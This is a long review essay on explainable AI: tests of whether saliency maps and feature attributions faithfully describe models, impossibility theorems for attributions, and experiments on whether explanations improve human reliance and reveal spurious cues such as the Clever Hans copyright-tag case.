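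Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it has no association with the outcome but helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Suppose a bank's income figures include one-off bonuses unrelated to repayment, and a separate column records the bonuses. A good model subtracts the bonus from the income, so the bonus gets a negative attribution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and the deletion test itself, and treats this as a serious fault. The negative attribution describes the model correctly, but it is a fault if readers want to learn about borrowers, because they could conclude that people with bonuses repay less often.

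This complicates tests on synthetic data, because a tester who knows how the data were generated still can't be sure which features a model trained on them uses. The tester can avoid the problem by writing the model by hand, like the loan formula, but an explanation method that works on a short formula may still fail on a large network.

Another objection is that people can improve ROAR scores without learning anything about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph in a collection without using any information about a network. Retrained networks were 71 percent accurate after random pixels were removed, but 28 percent accurate after a single random rectangle was removed, because the missing pixels could no longer be inferred from their neighbours.

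Song and colleagues therefore blurred the maps from various methods before ranking the pixels. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that blurring a map can't add information about the network. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. Some of the gains were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, gave mixed results. The bias may also partly explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad scored well. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

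### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests a less demanding requirement. If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a medical scan looks the same when the network has been trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

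Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but randomizing the model's weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, either alone or combined with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network.

When integrated gradients and gradient times input were used to map a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar, but the signed scores lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by pixel values, which carry the shape of the picture into the map. A user who judged the map only by eye could therefore have mistaken the output of a network with randomized weights for a real explanation.

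The outcome of these tests depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label them by only one of the two. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed. In a photograph with one prominent object, a map may fall on that object whether or not the network has learned anything, so similar maps before and after randomization are weaker evidence against a method than they seem. This finding removes one argument against guided backpropagation, but the proof that it mostly reconstructs the input image still counts against it.

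The two tests can rule out a method that ignores the model, but passing them doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly. A procedure that drew new random dots each time would pass both, because its maps would always change.

Different tests also give conflicting results. Plain gradients passed the randomisation tests but did worse than random pixels under ROAR. Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation tests, but applying VarGrad or squared SmoothGrad to it gave the best ROAR scores on one set of bird photographs. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that such tests measure different properties and that none covers everything people mean by faithfulness.

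There is still no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation describes a model truly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Faithfulness is only one of their aims, alongside others such as brevity, plausibility and low computing requirements. The review attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of a known correct explanation to compare against. If a network recognises a bird and the explanation map highlights the sky, the network may be relying on the sky or the map may be wrong, and the map alone isn't enough to tell which. A map that highlights the bird may also be wrong, and can make a bad model look sensible.

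### Questions that attributions can't answer

Even exact feature attributions are not enough to answer some questions about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term.

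Suppose two lenders use additive models that differ only in the term for income, which is 2*I* for the first lender and 6*I* − 2*I*² for the second, where *I* is income relative to the average. Both terms are 0 for the average applicant and 4 for an applicant with *I* = 2, so any complete and linear method must give her income 4 points under both models. But if her income rises to *I* = 3, she gains 2 points with the first lender and loses 4 with the second. The attribution compares her income with the baseline, so it doesn't show how her score would change if her income moved from its present level.

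The theorem extends this to almost any question about how the model behaves near an input. Imagine a user who looks at a feature's attribution and then decides which of two behaviours the model has, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all models with the second. Then

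specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution guarantees no improvement over guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. However the model behaves near the applicant, changing it elsewhere can give the attribution any value.

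This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether the explanations could show if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying each feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

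People do use attributions for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing it on the model. For example, a lender can check whether more income would help an applicant by running the model with a higher income. Testing many features at once takes many runs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 percent of models that react to small changes, with no false positives, if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

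Using one number per feature is part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed where these fail. In the loan model, giving 2 points to income, 1 to savings and 4 to the pair would avoid dividing the joint points arbitrarily. In a talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog in 2023, Ulrike von Luxburg presented an extension of Shapley values that includes such interactions. It reproduces a model exactly if it includes interactions among as many features as the model does. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. A model that combines all of its 30 features could need more than a billion numbers, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

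### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

In November 2026, Günther and colleagues published a broader result that also covers gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. They started from what the user already knows about the model, such as that it is linear or a decision tree with at most five levels. This knowledge leaves a set of possible models. The prediction reduces the set to those that give the applicant her actual score, and the explanation reduces it further. The explanation is informative if this last step restricts what the remaining models could predict for other people. More precisely, if we draw enough other people at random, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of outputs for them that was possible before.

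Suppose the user knows only that the applicant scored 7 and that the gradient at her position is (5, 5). If the user also knew that the model was linear, they could work out everyone's score, because only 5*I* + 5*S* − 8 would fit. But if the model might be any smooth function, the user can't infer any other applicant's score from the gradient, because a smooth function can match any scores for the others and still bend sharply near her to have the stated slope. The real loan model gives the average applicant a score of 0, while the linear one gives −8.

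The same pattern holds for the other explanations:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | A function with limited slopes that can't change abruptly |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100 percent | A tree of any depth | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |
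| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |

For SHAP, the reason is that the values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If features vary continuously, a random sample of other people will almost certainly contain nobody with exactly her income or her savings. A deep enough tree can give each person in the sample a tiny region of their own, with any output, and leave the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2*ᴷ* regions, so it cannot do this if the sample is large enough. The proof uses a sample that large, about a million people for a depth of 20, so "informative" can be a very weak guarantee.

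Anchors and counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth if they come with a stronger guarantee. An anchor with 100 percent precision, like the refused applicant's, guarantees the same decision for everyone who satisfies its rule. If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different decision, everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. But practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The user then learns only the decision at one other point, and the model could make any decision at the points around it.

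Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results in the table still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap. They hold even when the provider is honest and the software makes no errors, although providers can also deliberately give misleading explanations. The results cover only tabular data, and the researchers leave images and text to future work.

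The definition of "informative" is strict, so some of these results sound worse than they are. If an anchor has a precision of 99 percent, a random person who satisfies its rule has a 99 percent chance of getting the same decision, which is useful to know. The anchor still counts as uninformative, because any particular sample of people could all belong to the other 1 percent. Günther and colleagues suggest extending the theory to conclusions that hold with high probability. Until someone does, the theorems show that these explanations support no certain conclusions about other cases, but do not establish how often a careful guess would be right.

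They also proved that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose terms are trees of any depth, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. An applicant can use SHAP to find out how many points her income added compared with the average, but not how the model would score someone else, or how it would score her if her income changed.

### Explanations as statistics

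In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that explanations are best understood as statistics that summarise a complicated function. An average salary doesn't reveal what any one employee earns, and many different payrolls have the same average. People don't consider the average false for those reasons, because it answers an exact question and they know roughly what that question is. On this view, the five answers for the loan applicant are five statistics of the same function, and they aren't false just because many other functions share them.

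This seems the most sensible way to read an attribution, and it fits the theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that users should start from an exact question, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code. But the defence works only if users know which statistic the software computed, including its baseline, and have a question it answers. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed mostly looked for the top features without such a question and expected every method to agree on them.

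Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 conference papers. Of these, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, but few formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. The researchers checked a random 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them.

A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that users choose explanation methods mainly for convenience. In describing a recent project, 18 said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it (they could give several reasons). To check the explanations, 15 compared them with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, so it would count against an explanation that faithfully showed a model relying on a spurious cue. Twelve used quantitative measures, and eight either didn't evaluate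 faithfulness or assumed it. Although 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful, 15 said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. People who like explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey.

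## Do explanations help people rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. A loan officer, for example, has to decide whether to accept or override each of a model's recommendations. To find out whether explanations help her, researchers have to compare her decisions with and without them, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

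### How do researchers measure reliance?

Suppose a lender's model gives the right recommendation, approve or refuse, on 80 of 100 applications. One officer follows every recommendation. Another follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Each makes 80 correct decisions, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the overreliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations an officer follows, is 100 percent for the first officer and 50 percent for the second. The underreliance rate, the share of right recommendations an officer rejects, is 0 percent for the first and 12.5 percent for the second.

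Suppose the second officer starts to see explanations, finds the model more convincing, and follows 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. She now agrees with the model 92 times instead of 80, but still makes 80 correct decisions. An explanation that helped her tell good advice from bad would lead her to follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

The overreliance rate also includes mistakes that the advice didn't cause. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide alone first, and then show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that use the first decision. Suppose that before she saw any explanations, the second officer's first decision was wrong on 30 of the 80 applications where the model was right, and she switched to the right answer on 20 of them.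 Where the model was wrong, her first decision was right on 12 of the 20, and she kept to it on 10. Then

relative AI reliance = 20/30 = 0.67

relative self-reliance = 10/12 = 0.83

Of the 10 wrong recommendations that she followed, 8 matched mistakes she had already made. The model misled her only twice.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. This procedure probably changes the behaviour it measures, because someone who has already worked through a case can more easily notice bad advice. Most of the participants were lay people rather than experts in the task, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI.

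A questionnaire about trust is much easier to run, but it measures a person's attitude to the whole system, while good reliance means following the model in some cases and not in others. An officer can trust a model because it usually agrees with her, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she has no time to check. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation between explainability and trust, of about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

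### Do people understand more when the explanation is more accurate?

People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on a task where neither expertise nor intuition could help. Each participant saw a jagged curve and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. The label depended on one short stretch, which contained an added peak for A or an added valley for B. The rest of the curve had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so the stretch was hard to find without help.

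A heat map over the curve showed participants where to look. It covered exactly the right stretch for one group, but for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped that stretch by 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

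| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

People shown either of the two least accurate types of heat map did little better than chance, yet well over a third of them thought they understood the AI. Ratings correlated with performance only in the group with fully correct heat maps, and even there the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. A developer who surveyed users about a faulty explanation method could easily conclude that it worked.

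Explanation accuracy did matter, but Baer and colleagues couldn't determine how much people need. Reducing it from 100 to 85 percent lowered performance by 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Reducing it from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference, probably because performance was already close to its lowest level. Improving an explanation's faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users if the explanation is still too inaccurate to use or was already accurate enough.

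Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 percent of the labels correctly, and many others stayed near chance. The heat map showed them where the evidence was, but they still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the rule correctly when asked, nine described a different one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heat map without being able to put the rule into words.

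The AI in this experiment was always right, so the experiment measured how well people could predict its outputs, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on decisions. It is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between options with or without help. It reports each effect as a difference in accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants.

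People who received an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They outperformed people who saw the predictions alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so nearly all the benefit came from the predictions. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the first difference is about 8 points and the second a little over 1.

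Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from excluding participants after assigning them to groups. In comparisons with AI alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag found no sign that researchers had selectively published favourable results.

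The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the last two estimates were imprecise and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. After Haag removed five unusual estimates, the remaining results varied little more than chance would produce, and the average effect was 0.10. This suggests that most of the explanations tested so far have had similarly small effects on accuracy, rather than greatly improving it in some tasks and reducing it in others.

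Haag compared people with and without explanations. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied this test to 74 studies with 370 experimental conditions. On average, the combination did worse than the better partner. It beat the better partner where people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse where the AI was more accurate. Explanations made no reliable difference to how well the combination did.

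Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that participants had simply had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out which of their answers were correct. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 studies, separating those that gave this feedback from those that didn't:

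| Did participants see explanations and feedback? | Combination compared with the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could plausibly help people use explanations. If an officer learns that the model was wrong about several applicants whose scores rested mainly on savings, she can be more careful when she next sees that explanation. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those studies may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so the person and model together may have done no better than the better of the two alone.

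Feedback may also be hard to provide in practice. A lender often waits years to learn whether the people it approved repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have.

### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, gave a reason why early studies looked more promising. In those studies, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, and more accurate alone than the two together. Anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

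Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as deciding whether a book or beer review was positive. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation or each of the two possible answers. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on every task, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the recommendation and confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

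This makes confidence a strong alternative to explanations, since it takes a single number and no explanation software. But it has to be calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, badly calibrated scores improved accuracy by only about 2 percent. People tended to accept wrong recommendations that had high confidence scores and reject correct ones that had low scores.

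A convincing explanation may mislead even people with experience of the task. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. It found that recommendations with reasons may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

### What could an explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the problem from decision theory. They ask how much an explanation could improve a decision if the person used it perfectly. Let *S* be the fact that matters, such as whether an applicant will repay. Let *V* be everything the decision-maker can see, and *u*(*a*, *S*) the payoff from taking action *a*. The best average payoff that anyone could achieve with *V* is

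*R*(*V*) = E[ max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *S*) | *V*] ]

The inner average is the expected payoff of an action given what the person sees. An ideal reasoner picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The outer average is over all the cases that might come up.

Suppose this reasoner can see the applicant's features *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*. The software computes the explanation *Z* from these, so *Z* contains nothing about the applicant that they don't already contain. Guo and colleagues therefore prove that

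*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The same argument applies to the prediction if the reasoner can see all the model's inputs. An ideal reasoner already knows how often people like the refused applicant repay, so neither her score nor her Shapley values would change the decision.

The proof assumes that the reasoner knows exactly how every combination of features relates to repayment. Real loan officers don't know this, which is why a lender would use a model. The result also doesn't apply if the officer sees only the score, because the attributions would then reveal something about the applicant's income and savings. But it does show that when someone already has the features and the prediction, an explanation can help only by making up for a limit in that person's knowledge, attention or reasoning. A developer who expects an explanation to help should be able to identify that limit.

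Guo and colleagues turn this into three quantities that researchers can estimate. Suppose that approving every loan applicant is right 60 percent of the time, because 60 percent repay, and that an ideal reasoner with all the features would be right 80 percent of the time.

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the information about individual applicants. Here it is 80 − 60 = 20 points.
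- The *human-complementary value* is the part that people don't already capture. If an ideal reasoner could reach 72 percent from the officers' unaided decisions alone, it is 80 − 72 = 8 points.
- The *behavioural value* is what changes when real people get the explanation. If officers are right 72 percent of the time without it and 73 percent with it, it is 1 point, an eighth of what was possible.

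A researcher can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation. If either is very small, the experiment can't show much benefit, however good the explanation is.

A reanalysis of the book and beer reviews by Guo and colleagues helps explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. The behavioural values ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so there was little reason to expect a benefit.

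An earlier experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews gave very different results. People did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that LIME scored highly raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7 (interval 3 to 10). Random highlights can't show why a review is fake, so they probably helped by making the AI's recommendation more convincing. This improves accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the person. Without the random highlights, researchers could have mistaken most of the gain from LIME for evidence that it had helped people understand the model.

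A person may also have information that the model lacks. If an officer knows that an applicant has just lost her job, and an explanation shows that the score depended heavily on income, the officer has reason to distrust the score. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and led to more accurate decisions.

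Chan's participants also avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination, and an explanation can't prevent discrimination if the people who could act on it choose not to see it. The participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these contained only financial reasons or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics.

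### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking a model's advice against the consequences of being wrong, so bias alone doesn't explain why they accept bad advice. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task alone.

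Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Finding the exit may take minutes, but if the explanation is a path drawn on the maze, people can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. A long written list of turns describes the same path but is much harder to check. The experiments varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

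This account could explain many of the disappointing results. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes two kinds of earlier experiment. In some, the task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, was so easy that people could do it as quickly as they could read the explanation. In others, the task was hard and the explanation was just as hard to follow. The explanations didn't make mistakes easier to catch in either kind. Similarly, a loan officer who sees "income 4, savings 3" can't tell from those numbers whether the applicant will repay, so she has no quick way to check the recommendation.

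Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version asked for a decision before showing the AI's recommendation, another made people wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though they still accepted many. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

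A partial explanation can have a similar effect, because the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. In both tasks, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In their review, Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, and report that ordinary explanations based on features or examples had no effect.

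### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether 457 hospital clinicians in the United States would notice when an explanation gave a bad reason. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They saw an ordinary model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. The biased model might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly used.

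| What the clinicians saw | Change from an unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped a little, but they didn't protect patients from a biased model. The clinicians were reading short case descriptions, and with real patients they might have been more careful or had less time to be careful.

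This is close to the situation in which people most want explanations for safety. The model relied on a spurious cue, and experts were looking at heat maps that contained evidence of it. But a highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't make it clear that the model is using age. A clinician who has never considered that possibility may take the patch for a sign of disease that she missed.

### Written explanations by language models

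Large language models now give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose, which people find much easier to read than attributions. These reasons are usually arguments for the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. They can still help a reader judge the answer, because a false statement or bad argument in them is evidence against it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations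 contradicted themselves, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compared language models' explanations on two very different tasks. The figures here are from its August 2026 revision, as reported in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy didn't improve at that step.

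A second experiment with the same kind of puzzle divided 100 people into five groups. Those who saw written explanations avoided the AI's mistakes 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw its estimated probabilities. However, each group had only about 20 people, and in the revised analysis the differences in avoiding mistakes fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The first version of the paper called the result a "Persuasion Paradox", but the revision dropped the phrase and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

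The other task supports that conclusion. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. This time the language model's explanations did best:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |
| Explanation adapted from experts | 55.5% |
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
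| Stated probability | 47.0% |

Only the first group did better than the AI alone. It also avoided 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0 percent for the group that saw probabilities. With 20 people per group and four wrong AI answers per person, that would be 38 mistakes avoided instead of 28, which is a small difference to base a conclusion on.

Written reasons may have done better on logic because they were easier to check. If the explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check the passage. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern means translating the words back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. But the AI and the style of explanation also differed between the two tasks, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

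## Do explanations reveal faults before they do harm?

Unlike a loan officer with a queue of applications, a developer checking a model before release can look at hundreds of explanations, edit inputs to test a suspicion, and retrain the model if the suspicion is correct. She most needs help finding spurious cues, because ordinary testing often misses them.

### Why good test results can hide a fault

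Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples set aside before training. These come from the same source as the training data, so a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data also accompanies it in the test data. A model that relies on the cue passes the test, then fails when the cue disappears.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built an extreme case from microscope images of tissue. The images came from two hospitals and differed slightly in colour. In the training data, 98 percent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 percent of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network classified 198 of 200 held-out images correctly. The two it got wrong were the only two held-out images with one of the rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis. On a test set with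 equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy was 55.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The worse of two models can also have the higher held-out accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, which contained giveaways such as authors' names and message headers, and the other on posts with many of these removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6 percent) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0 percent). People with no training in machine learning looked at the words that LIME ranked highest in a few posts, and most of them picked the better classifier. An attribution can reveal that a model relies on such giveaways even when every prediction is correct, because it shows which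 parts of the input influenced the prediction.

### Wolves, horses and chest X-rays

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

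| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fault was certainly real. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. It is less certain how much the explanations contributed. No comparison group reviewed the classifier a second time without them, and the two mistakes were already a strong hint. The students also never saw explanations of a sound classifier, and they might have distrusted that one too.

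*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. The paper compares two classifiers, a neural network and one using an older technique, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their scores for recognising horses were almost equal, at 81.60 and 80.45 percent. But maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded to the horse and rider, while the older classifier responded mainly to the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

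The researchers confirmed the fault by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

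1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
3. Plot the groups, and look for ones that stand clearly apart.
4. Have a person inspect examples from each group and judge whether the model is using a sound reason.

For the older classifier, this produced four groups of horse photographs. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. To make photographs square, the software had padded them by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's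 output, so this is good evidence that explanations can lead researchers to a fault nobody suspected.

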